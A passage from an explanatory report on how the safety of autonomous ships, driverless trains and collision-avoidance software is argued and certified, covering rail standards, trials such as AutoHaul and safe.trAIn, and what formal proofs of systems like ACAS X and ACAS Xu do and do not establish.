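This is more informative than a count of successful test runs, because it directs effort to the weak points and explicitly covers untested cases. The confidence level still depends on the model. A standard Gaussian process assumes that similar encounters produce similar scores, but a collision-avoidance system's decisions can change abruptly. If the other ship starts ten metres further left, the software may turn its own ship to port instead of starboard. A narrow band of failures could then lie between two tests that passed comfortably. The result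 also applies only to the chosen range of encounters, the written requirements and the simulator's representation of the world.

In *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, Krasowski and Althoff (2021) wrote the collision rules for two power-driven ships as logical formulas with adjustable thresholds. They evaluated the formulas on recorded movements of more than 1,200 vessels in three American coastal areas. Real traffic is a useful check because a formula that classifies a large share of ordinary, uneventful encounters as violations is probably an incorrect version of the rule.

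In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), the same two researchers used such formulas to restrict a learning system while it operated, so that at each step it could choose only from actions already checked against the formal rules. In simulations of critical encounters, it never broke those rules or collided, whereas systems trained without the restriction frequently did both. As with other forms of run-time assurance, the guarantee covers only the rules the researchers formalised, and these leave out most of what sailors mean by good seamanship.

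### Equivalent to which crew?

Equivalence requires a comparison, but the IMO has not put a figure on the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", a phrase the Code uses repeatedly. The Code forbids fallback states that create an "intolerable risk", which it defines as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. The applicant and the flag state agree on the criteria for each ship.

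The crew is the hardest part to compare. Two conventional ships may both meet the rules on paper, even if one is well run with a rested officer on the bridge and the other has an exhausted officer working there alone at night. If regulators use the average crew as the baseline, software could qualify while making mistakes that a good officer would not, but if they use the best crew, many ships already at sea would fail the standard.

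Accident statistics are of limited use for showing that an autonomous ship is as safe as a crewed one. Suppose conventional ships of a given type have one serious collision per 100 ship-years. By the zero-failure formula, an owner would need 300 ship-years without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that an autonomous ship collides no more often. Four ships would take 75 years to accumulate that record, and software updates would undermine much of the earlier evidence.

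Removing the crew also changes who is at risk. A ship with no one aboard cannot lose a crew member in a fire or a fall, so it might cause fewer deaths overall even if it collided slightly more often. But those extra collisions would put people on other vessels at greater risk. The Code does not specify whether a gain for the crew may offset a loss for others. The fairer approach is to require that outsiders face no greater risk, since they gain little from the change and have no say in it.

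Defenders of equivalence can reply that a numerical target would not solve the problem, because aviation has one and there is still no way to measure whether software meets it. Comparing functions one at a time also gives clear answers for many of them, such as camera coverage or fire detection. This defence works well for equipment but less well for keeping a lookout and avoiding collisions, because the existing rules rely on a person for those tasks and never specify how well that person must perform them.

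Researchers could measure at least part of that performance by putting licensed officers and the software through the same simulated encounters and scoring both with the same formulas. If officers failed 3% of encounters and the software failed 2%, about 3,800 encounters each would normally be enough to detect the difference. At 20 minutes per encounter, the officers would need nearly 1,300 hours in the simulator, which is expensive but feasible for a government or a group of classification societies. The officers would be alert and know they were being watched, so their scores would set a fairly demanding baseline. Researchers would learn little about very rare situations this way.

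Without a shared baseline, the standard a ship must meet may depend on where its owner registers it. Owners can often choose the country, and IMO notes concerns that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. The committee has agreed to an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies will report how the voluntary Code works in practice. It ran out of time to design this phase in May 2026 and left the reporting template and data repository for its December meeting. The reports would show how autonomous ships compare with crewed ones only if crewed ships recorded their near misses in the same way.

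## How driverless trains are approved

Lille has run a metro without drivers since 1983, decades before the IMO had a code for autonomous ships. Railways reached unattended operation first largely because a train's software has little to decide. The rails do the steering, so the software controls only when the train starts, how fast it goes and when it brakes. Signalling equipment detects which stretches of track have trains on them, and a central system sets how far each train may travel. The software on a train needs its position and that limit, but doesn't have to detect other trains or predict their movements.

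A train can also respond to most faults by stopping, which makes its computers easier to design. Suppose a train has two computers that each fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and it brakes whenever their outputs differ. An accident then requires the second computer to fail in the same way before the comparison exposes the first failure. If the comparison takes at most an hour, the rate is about

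2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 1 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

An aircraft whose two flight-control computers disagree cannot simply switch both off. The calculation covers only random hardware faults, not software faults, because two computers running the same faulty program will agree on the wrong answer. Stopping a train is also safe only if the brakes hold. In 2018 a loaded BHP ore train with 268 wagons, which was not driverless, ran away in Western Australia and was deliberately derailed, according to ICT Career's *Driverless train derails*.

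### Grades of automation

International standards for urban rail define five grades of automation (GoA), which other railways have also adopted.

| Grade | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | A driver drives by sight, with no automatic protection | Street tram |
| GoA 1 | A driver drives, and equipment can brake the train if the driver makes a mistake | Most main lines |
| GoA 2 | Software drives between stations; a driver starts the train, watches the track and handles emergencies | Thameslink in central London |
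| GoA 3 | Software drives; an attendant on board handles emergencies | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| GoA 4 | Software drives, with no staff on board | Driverless lines of the Nuremberg U-Bahn |

The hardest step is from GoA 2 to GoA 3, because nobody in the cab is watching the track any more.

At GoA 2 and above, railways usually split the work between two systems. Automatic train operation drives the train, and automatic train protection applies the brakes if the train is going too fast to stop within its permitted distance. This arrangement is a form of run-time assurance, so only the protection system needs the highest integrity level for the hazard of overrunning that distance.

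### From a hazard to an approved train

European suppliers of train-control systems follow three linked standards. Under EN 50126, which covers the whole system, engineers list the hazards, decide how often each is tolerable, and divide the necessary protection among the parts of the railway. EN 50129 sets out how the supplier should assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. EN 50716 covers the software.

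Engineers might set a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a train passing the end of its permitted track, which puts the protection function at SIL 4. The two computers described above would meet this rate for hardware faults and leave some room for other causes. For the software, SIL 4 determines which methods the team uses and how independent its checkers must be.

Under EU law, an applicant can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways: by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the design with a similar system already in accepted use, or by estimating the risk explicitly and comparing it with a set criterion. Applicants for a new driverless metro can rely heavily on codes of practice and on comparison with existing driverless metros. Applicants for a driverless regional train have no driverless predecessor to use, so they can only compare the design with a train that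 has a driver.

If a team uses one of the combinations of techniques approved in the software standard, the independent assessor must accept that choice and check only that the team applied it correctly. A team may justify another combination, but the assessor may reject it.

### How the software standard grades techniques

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) is the current edition of EN 50716. It replaced EN 50128, and European countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, grades each technique by integrity level:

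| Technique | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the software in tests | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Tracing requirements through to code and tests | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Static analysis (checking code without running it) | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof of a component | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Separately written versions of a program | Recommended | Highly recommended |
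| AI and machine learning | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique must explain in writing what it did instead.

SIL 3 allows ten times as many dangerous failures as SIL 4, but CENELEC asks for the same software techniques at both levels. DO-178C has a similar weakness, since its Levels A and B differ by only two objectives. CENELEC acknowledges that nobody knows how to prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults, particularly specification faults.

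CENELEC highly recommends formal proof for components at SIL 4, the highest level, but does not require it. The approved combinations are testing and coverage measurement with either formal proof or static analysis. The developers of Paris Metro line 14 chose proof. A team that proves a component correct must still test it. CENELEC also highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and 4 for the data that adapts a general product to one line. This is sensible, because a wrong speed limit in the data can derail a train even if its program has no errors.

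Although machine learning is "not recommended", a team may use it at any safety integrity level (SIL) if it records its reasons. The team must then persuade the assessor, and there is no agreed method for doing so. CENELEC lists four unsolved problems: getting training data that is complete and accurate enough, verifying software whose structure nobody can analyse, checking that the software has learned the right function, and preventing tiny changes in an image from changing the software's output. CENELEC was not confident that techniques still under development would solve them.

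CENELEC's draft amendment, *Railway Applications* (2026), went out for comment in April 2026 and is scheduled for publication in April 2027. It adds guidance on AI, including generative AI tools for developing software, but no new technical requirements. The Estonian standards body EVS (2026) describes a plan to acknowledge uses of AI in areas that are not critical to safety. The amendment is therefore unlikely to give suppliers an agreed way to get approval for machine-learning software that protects people on the track.

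### Closed metros and open track

Main lines equipped with the European Train Control System (ETCS) already have protection software built to SIL 4, like that of a driverless metro, but trains on nearly all of them still have drivers. The metro differs mainly in its civil engineering. Software prevents collisions between trains on both, but the metro also has fences, platform doors and a dedicated line, which remove most of the other hazards a driver would have to look for.

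Existing railways fit this explanation. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) charts rail automation by grade and by how constrained the operating conditions are. It places driverless metros at the constrained end and lists only research at the open end. The Finnish research centre VTT likewise finds that existing driverless trains run on purpose-built or isolated networks, such as Vancouver's SkyTrain.

Controlling the environment is expensive, especially on an old line. *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026) reports that almost every American transit system still requires an operator on board. Honolulu already has a fully automated line, Los Angeles wants to build one, and Washington has advanced a plan to convert an existing line. Critics question whether the labour savings would justify the initial cost.

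On an open line, a person or a detection system has to watch for people, fallen trees and vehicles, and has to spot them from much further away as speed rises. With the braking assumed earlier for a metro, a train needs about 84 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 670 metres from 125 km/h. A detector that is good enough for a depot may therefore have too short a range for the line outside it.

### AutoHaul: a heavy freight railway

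Rio Tinto's AutoHaul carries iron ore across the Pilbara, a sparsely populated region of Western Australia. According to Stockhead, the network has about 200 trains and more than 1,700 km of track, linking 16 mines to four port terminals. The trains run at GoA 4 under ETCS. A loaded train weighs about 37,000 tonnes and needs more than 700 metres to stop, according to a presentation by Hughes (2022) of Rio Tinto.

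Australia's rail regulator accredits railway operators, so Rio Tinto had to show that it could manage the risks of the whole operation. It built up experience in stages:

1. In early 2017, trains began running autonomously with a driver on board to monitor them, according to Rail UK.
2. That October, a train completed a pilot run of nearly 100 km with nobody on board.
3. By the time of the approval, trains were covering more than 65% of the network's kilometres autonomously, still with drivers watching, as iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval* reported.
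4. In May 2018 the regulator approved autonomous operation, and Rio Tinto (2018) announced that it would introduce the trains in phases.

In Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, a project staff member recalls that convincing the regulator was one of the biggest challenges because there were so many hazards to deal with.

AutoHaul is less closed off from the public than a metro. Hughes counted 47 public level crossings in its territory, all with active warnings such as lights. But if a car drives onto a crossing 300 metres ahead of a train that needs 700 metres to stop, a train driver could do little except sound the horn. The crossing has to provide most of the protection whether or not the train has a driver, so removing the driver reduces safety less there than it would on a tram.

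By 2022 the trains had covered more than 30 million km without drivers, or 600,000 hours at an assumed average of 50 km/h. Even if the software had never failed dangerously, this record would only be enough to support a claim that it fails dangerously at most once per 200,000 hours, while SIL 4 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* describes a driverless train on the railway hitting a stationary one in May 2024 and derailing 22 wagons. The regulator's early account differed, saying that a recovery train had run into the broken-down driverless train it was sent to collect. If so, the accident happened in an unusual situation where people had stepped in. ICT Career reports that the regulator's preliminary findings on another derailment suggested the onboard safety systems had worked as intended.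 Neither accident appears to have injured anyone, partly because so few people are near the track.

### safe.trAIn: an argument for learned obstacle detection

Siemens and the other partners in the German research project safe.trAIn wanted to build a safety case for a driverless regional train that uses machine learning to detect people and heavy obstacles on open track, a problem that AutoHaul mostly avoids.

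The project chose to compare its system with an existing one, a human driver. Zeller gives the target as "overall as good as driver", which the project translated into missing no more than 1% of the obstacles the train must detect. This is more definite than anything in the MASS Code, which doesn't specify how good a ship's lookout must be.

The 1% failure rate is the share of obstacles missed, while 10⁻⁹ is a rate of failure per hour, so the two can't be compared directly. If a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours and fails to detect 1% of them, it misses one per million hours. That is still a thousand times the rate in the signalling example. The project's defence is that drivers also miss obstacles.

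The target is also low enough to test. By the zero-failure formula, 300 independent encounters without a miss would support it with 95% confidence. However, the encounters would have to be representative of the real line. The target also does not limit false alarms, so a train that often braked unnecessarily could still meet it.

The proposed design combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and uses both learned and conventional detectors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight* (2023) applies the same idea to freight trains, using redundant channels that fail independently. If two detectors each miss 5% of obstacles independently, together they miss only 0.25%. But if 1% of obstacles appear in fog that blinds both detectors, together they miss at least 1%, or four times as many.

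To organise the rest of the argument, the project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as wrong labels, poor robustness and unreliable behaviour in rare situations. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, demonstrate the method on a network that marks the track in camera images. For robustness, a team might proceed as follows:

1. It makes the concern specific to the train, for example that heavy rain could make the network lose the track.
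2. It sets a requirement that someone can check, such as how closely the network's marking must match a person's in rain.
3. It tests the network, improves it if necessary and adds the results to the safety case.

Choosing the threshold is the weak step. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) acknowledges that a concern's effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear, so experts have to use their judgement.

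The project's researchers found suitable methods for most of the concerns but could not demonstrate that four were under control: differences between synthetic and real data, rare situations, the network's uncertainty, and changes in operating data over time. The project did not address uncertainty. Methods for detecting changes in data exist, but the project had not applied them to its train. According to the German standards institute DIN, the project validated its concept in a virtual test field, so the problem with synthetic data affects the other evidence too. Until someone shows that the simulated obstacles are realistic enough, good results in the virtual test field provide little evidence of how the system would perform on a real line.

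### Main-line trials in 2026

AutomatedTrain, a German project that ended in September 2026, automated a much easier task, the trip between a depot and the first platform. The train ran at no more than 40 km/h and, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, without passengers. ETCS prevented collisions with other trains, so the obstacle detector did not have to. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) reports that a Siemens train made this trip without a driver at a test centre and reacted to obstacles automatically. Another detector ran only in shadow mode on the Stuttgart S-Bahn, a real passenger network.

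The independent assessor TÜV Süd examined the project's architecture and requirements, which followed the first five phases of EN 50126, before detailed design, validation and acceptance. In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, an executive concludes that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. The trial supports this conclusion for slow trips at a test centre, but not yet for passenger service.

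Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes a Dutch trial that went further, with 49 GoA 4 runs between Hengelo and Enschede in 2025, on a working line with a speed limit of 125 km/h. A safety driver stayed on board, and staff in Utrecht could drive the train remotely. The runs covered 392 km in under ten hours, mostly in daylight and fairly dry weather. Even if every run had been faultless, so few hours would only support a claim that the system fails no more than about once every three hours.

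Sputnik's *Russia Puts Fully Self-Driving Train on Open City Rails* (2026) claims that a train in Moscow already runs on open track with nobody in the cab. Sputnik is a state outlet, and the claim is weak evidence that an independent body has accepted the train's obstacle detection.

The largest commercial commitment is in Copenhagen, where the Danish State Railways ordered 226 GoA 4 trains for the city's S-bane in February 2026. Stadler (2026), one of the suppliers, calls the S-bane the world's largest open railway with this grade of automation. The line runs mostly in the open air, but its trains don't share tracks with freight or long-distance traffic.

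## What a formal proof establishes and what it assumes

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. A computer usually checks each step. A proof can cover every combination of speed, position and signal that a train may meet, which is more than any test programme can try. Whether the real vehicle also has the property depends on how well the model matches the vehicle and its surroundings.

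### How the main techniques work

Cofer and Miller, in *DO-333 Case Studies*, demonstrate three techniques on the same example, a flight guidance system with two channels.

One of them, model checking, explores every state that a system can reach. Suppose only one channel should ever be in command, and the pilot can press a button to swap them. The tool starts from the initial state and follows every possible event, including a lost message between the channels, until it finds no new states. If a lost message can leave both channels in command, the tool lists the steps that lead there. The number of states is the main limit, since 40 on-off variables have about a trillion combinations. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes software that translates engineers' existing design models into a form that model checkers can read.

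Abstract interpretation tracks the range of values that each variable can have. If a program divides by s − 250, and the speed s always lies between 0 and 200, the divisor lies between −250 and −50, so the program never divides by zero. The ranges include every possible value, but they may also include impossible ones, which can cause false alarms. If the program instead divides by 1 + s − s, the divisor always equals 1, but a simple tool that combines the ranges gets −199 to 201. That range includes zero, so the tool warns of an error that cannot happen.

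In theorem proving, an engineer writes a contract for each piece of code, stating what it may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. A prover, often with human help, then tries to show that the code meets the contract. Suppose a function should choose the lower of two speed limits, a and b, and its contract requires only that the result be no higher than either. A function that always returns zero would keep the train from moving, but it meets this contract, so the prover cannot detect the problem. To rule it out, the contract must also require the result to equal a or b.

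### What DO-333 lets proof replace

Under DO-178B, formal proof could supplement the prescribed tests but not necessarily replace them. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods that came with DO-178C, lets applicants use proof instead of some tests. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain that this applies to checks of the code against its requirements, for both normal and abnormal inputs. Measures of test coverage do not apply to a proof, so the applicant must show four other things:

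- Every requirement has a proof, and someone has justified each assumption behind it, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The requirements specify an output for every possible input.
- The outputs depend only on the inputs that the design intends.
- Reviewers have looked for code that no requirement calls for, including code that can never run.

The spoiler program from the discussion of test coverage passed four tests that achieved full MC/DC, even though its brackets were missing. An attempt to prove that it meets the requirement "armed AND (weight on wheels OR wheels spinning)" would fail, because a proof must cover all eight combinations of the three conditions.

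Airbus has replaced some unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, with proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, A400M and A350. Engineers write a contract stating what each C function must do, and a tool tries to prove that the code fulfils it. The proof covers only the source code, so they also analyse the machine code that the compiler produces. Airbus writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it still tests the integrated software.

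Proof saves Airbus effort overall, partly because engineers can easily repeat it after a change. Dassault Aviation has used proof experimentally to check a few hundred conditions in the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them, and theorem provers handled the rest. The analysis took about a person-month to set up and saves roughly a person-month on each later release.

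### Paris Metro line 14

Engineers used the B method to develop the software that protects trains on the driverless line 14. This method makes proof part of development from the start. Engineers first write an abstract model and the properties that must always hold. They then add detail in steps until a tool can translate the model into program code. At each step, a tool generates proof obligations, which are statements the team must prove before it can rely on that step.

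Suppose a train at position p must never pass a limit L, and the abstract model lets it advance by d metres only if p + d ≤ L. The team must prove that a train within its limit before the move is still within it afterwards, which is easy. The next step stores the position in whole metres, rounded down. A train at 99.6 metres is then recorded as being at 99, so with a limit of 100 the software lets it advance another metre, to 100.6. The proof obligation for this step is false, and the team can't complete the proof until it corrects the rounding.

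For line 14, the developers wrote about 110,000 lines of B and generated about 86,000 lines of Ada, a language often used for safety-critical systems. The project involved about 29,000 proof obligations. Tools can prove most obligations automatically, but people have to help with the rest. On another large B project, tools proved 83% of the 23,000 obligations automatically, leaving about 3,900 that needed human help.

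The developers dropped unit tests because they had proved the individual components, but they still tested the assembled software. The current rail standard does not allow developers to skip unit tests.

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998. About a decade later, nobody had found a bug in the proved software, and it was still at version 1.0. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) credits the B method with more than 25 years of reliability, though CLEARSY sells the B tool and so has an interest in that conclusion. The paper also quotes an official of the metro's operator, who in 1998 called the software "almost perfect the first time", a slightly weaker claim than having no bugs.

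This is an excellent record but, like AutoHaul's, it is too short to confirm SIL 4. If 20 trains had each run 18 hours a day for 25 years without a dangerous software failure, their total would be about 3.3 million hours, roughly 1% of what the zero-failure formula requires.

The proof of a train-control program also depends on data about the line. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* describes the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where Siemens had also proved the control software with B. The proof assumed certain facts about the track layout, and engineers had to check these separately. If the data gave the wrong position for a set of points, the program could be correct and still let two trains collide.

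### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The line 14 developers wrote their software so that it could be proved correct. An optimisation produced the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, so researchers had to analyse it afterwards.

The designers of ACAS X divided possible encounters into a grid of states. Each state combines quantities such as the distance between the aircraft, their relative height and their climb rates. A model called a Markov decision process gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each advisory. The designers gave a near mid-air collision a large negative score and an advisory a small one, because unnecessary advisories disrupt flights. A computer then calculated the expected score of each advisory a in each state s:

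score(s, a) = immediate score + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × best score(s′).

The sum covers every possible next state, s′. The computer works backwards from the end of the encounter, so it has already calculated the best scores for the later states.

Suppose ACAS X scores a near collision at −10,000 and an advisory at −10. If the chance of a near collision is 0.5% without an advisory and 0.1% with a climb, giving no advisory scores −50 and advising a climb scores −10 − 10 = −20, so ACAS X tells the pilot to climb. If the chances are 0.05% and 0.01%, the scores are −5 and −11, so ACAS X gives no advisory, even though a climb would be safer.

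### What Jeannin and colleagues proved

The table was too large to analyse directly with proof methods for moving systems. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out independently of the table when each advisory would be safe. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

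Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft's lowest permitted height after t seconds, relative to its starting height, is

h(t) = v₀t + ½at²,

where v₀ is its initial vertical speed and a is the minimum upward acceleration, a quarter of g. Once the aircraft reaches the advised rate, the lowest path becomes a straight line. Every other path that complies with the advisory lies above this one, so an intruder that stays far enough below it is safe. A fuller version of the model gives the pilot up to five seconds to respond and allows for the aircraft accelerating the wrong way in the meantime.

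The researchers used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine sudden decisions with continuous motion. In simplified form, they proved that

safe start → [(safe advisory; motion)*] no near collision.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means the cycle can repeat any number of times. If the aircraft start in a safe position and every new advisory meets the researchers' definition of safe, the model never produces a near collision.

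Jeannin and colleagues' original definition of a safe position refers to every future moment. This makes the proof simpler, but *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) notes that such a definition is too inefficient to check on a real aircraft. They therefore derived formulas that need only simple arithmetic and proved them equivalent to the original definition. The ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive formulas of this kind automatically.

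### The counterexamples

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first checked about 4.5 million head-on states and found that about 1% failed the safety test. In roughly a quarter of those failures, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), they extended the comparison to 648.6 billion grid points. Assuming pilots took three seconds to respond, they found that at 2.3% of the points, about 15 billion, the system gave an unsafe advisory when a safe one was available.

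In one of these cases, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second. An intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate. The horizontal distance shrinks by 180 feet per second, so it reaches zero after about 22 seconds. ACAS X advises "do not climb", and the pilot immediately levels off at a quarter of g, gaining another 155 feet. The table gives heights relative to the aircraft's starting point.

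| Pilot's action | Aircraft's height when they meet | Intruder's height | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps climbing | 1,111 ft | 89 ft | 1,022 ft |
| Follows "do not climb" | 155 ft | 89 ft | 66 ft |

The advisory turns a safe crossing into a near collision. The investigation found that inaccurate timing of the horizontal approach was a major cause, and the designers began to improve the timing.

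Many of the 15 billion counterexamples may be harmless in practice. ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an advisory a few seconds later, but the comparison treats an advisory as unsafe unless the pilot could safely follow it indefinitely. The comparison also leaves out adjustments ACAS X makes in flight, such as when the aircraft is near the ground.

Even if there are no counterexamples at the grid points, there could be some between them, where ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points. Suppose three advisories score 10, 8 and 0 at one point and 0, 8 and 10 at the next. Halfway between, they score 5, 8 and 5, so ACAS X chooses the second advisory, which was not the best at either point.

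The 2015 proof also assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) instead treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre.

### Proving a limit for a small neural network

ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, originally used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Reviewers can't inspect these networks entry by entry as they could a table, but a tool can prove some of the networks' properties by tracking the range of values each neuron can take, as in abstract interpretation.

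A much smaller example shows how. Suppose a drone slows down when it drifts off its planned line. Its sideways position x lies between −10 and 10 metres, and a network with two neurons calculates by how many metres per second to slow:

R = max(0, x)

L = max(0, −x)

slowdown = 0.4R + 0.3L

Engineers want to prove that the slowdown never exceeds 5. R and L each lie between 0 and 10, so the slowdown is at most

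0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.

This bound is too high to prove that the network stays within the limit, but it does not show that the network exceeds it. The calculation treats R and L as if both could be 10 at once, when one of them is always zero. The tool can solve this by splitting the inputs into two cases.

| Position x | R | L | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| −10 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 |

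These cases cover every input, which proves that the slowdown never exceeds 4. If training had produced a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the slowdown could reach 6, and the tool could report x = 10 as a counterexample.

### What Reluplex found

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons of this kind. Splitting the problem into two cases for every neuron would produce 2^300 cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that avoids most of these splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture for run-time assurance. The tool tightens the ranges as it searches, and splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

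The researchers checked ten properties, some of them on only one network. "Clear of conflict" is the advice that no turn is necessary.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" always scores well when the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst choice in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
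| The network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain cases with an intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Both proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Six properties, each checked on one network | Four proved, one false, one without an answer |

People decided that the 35 failures were acceptable because the property was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn after the intruder is far away. The false property in the last row revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining the network.

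None of these properties covers a whole encounter. A network can give sensible advice in each situation taken separately and still steer the aircraft into a collision through a series of turns. To rule that out, engineers also have to model how the aircraft moves in response. Only four tools took part in a 2026 competition on neural networks that control moving systems.

### Neural network verification in 2026

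Tools for checking single networks have improved greatly since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The largest network had 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The competition allowed an average of about two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem, whereas Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property in the table.

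The size of the networks makes the progress look greater than it is. A typical proof for an image network shows that small changes to one particular picture do not alter the network's answer. This is useful evidence of robustness, but it does not show that the network recognises aircraft in pictures the proof did not cover. Ladner and colleagues still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem.

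Rounding also causes difficulties, because mathematical proofs usually treat numbers as exact, whereas computers store them with a limited number of digits. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that this left their results without a full guarantee. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a tiny amount, so one tool could receive credit for proving a property and another for disproving it. The 2026 rules are stricter, but results very close to a limit can still depend on how a computer rounds. An applicant would therefore need to prove the property for the arithmetic used by the aircraft's own computer, or leave a margin larger than any rounding error.

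### What a proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof of a vehicle's software takes several things as given, and engineers have to check them by other means.

| Assumption | Example of how it can fail | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The specification describes safe behaviour | The requirements for MCAS were dangerous however well the code met them | Safety assessment and trials of the whole vehicle |
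| The model matches the physical world | An intruder turns when the model assumes straight flight | Flight records and simulation |
| The sensors report the truth | A faulty sensor gives MCAS a false angle | Comparison of independent sensors |
| The compiler preserves the program's meaning | Correct source code becomes faulty machine code | Analysis or tests of the machine code |
| The hardware runs the program correctly | A particle flips a bit in memory, as probably happened on the A320 | Error detection and backup computers |

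People can break the assumptions too. The ACAS X theorem holds only if the pilot follows each advisory, so it does not cover the incorrect responses that Eurocontrol found to be common with TCAS. Jeannin and colleagues also mention the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, where TCAS and an air traffic controller had given conflicting instructions.

The proof tool may contain an error. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated a way to reduce this risk, in which the tool records its proof in a certificate and a separate program checks it. The applicant could then qualify the checker instead of the proof tool under the aviation rules for software tools.

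### Is such a proof worth much?

A sceptic could say that proof mainly removes errors that rarely cause accidents. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, no deaths had resulted from aircraft software failing to implement its requirements. Rushby reached a similar conclusion. A proof that the MCAS code met its requirements might have made regulators more confident in a dangerous system.

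Unit tests have the same weakness, which is a good reason to replace them with proofs but not to stop testing the whole vehicle. A flight test can show that a requirement is wrong or that the aircraft does not behave as the model predicts. Airbus and the developers of line 14 kept their later tests.

Attempts at proof can also uncover design errors, such as the problem with "do not climb", which came from how ACAS X estimated timing rather than from a coding mistake. Earlier testing of ACAS Xu had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every value of a continuous quantity. Even so, some of the problems that Jeannin and colleagues found had already turned up in simulation.

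Formal proof also makes assumptions easier to challenge. A proof that the 737 MAX would stay safe after an MCAS malfunction would have included Boeing's unsupported figures for pilots' reaction times as explicit assumptions. Someone would still have had to question those figures, but they would have been harder to overlook.

Aviation projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work, according to Moy and Ledinot. If proof does part of the verification for less, engineers have more time to examine the requirements.

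Formal proof is valuable even though it cannot rule out hazards that nobody has described. It is most useful when engineers can state the property precisely and check the assumptions separately, as with the requirement that a train stop within its permitted distance. For the requirement that aircraft "see and avoid" each other, a proof can establish only the parts that engineers have specified. How much a proof should count in the overall safety argument also depends on the other evidence.

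### Proofs written by AI

By 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs in research-level mathematics. In software verification, experts spent hundreds of hours on the ACAS X proof, and large projects using the B method can leave thousands of proof obligations for people to finish. AI could do much of this work and repeat it after each software update, which would make frequent changes less expensive to certify.

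An authority would not have to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, because a much simpler program can check every step and reject the proof if any step is invalid. The checker studied by Wagner and colleagues examines certificates from conventional tools in the same way.

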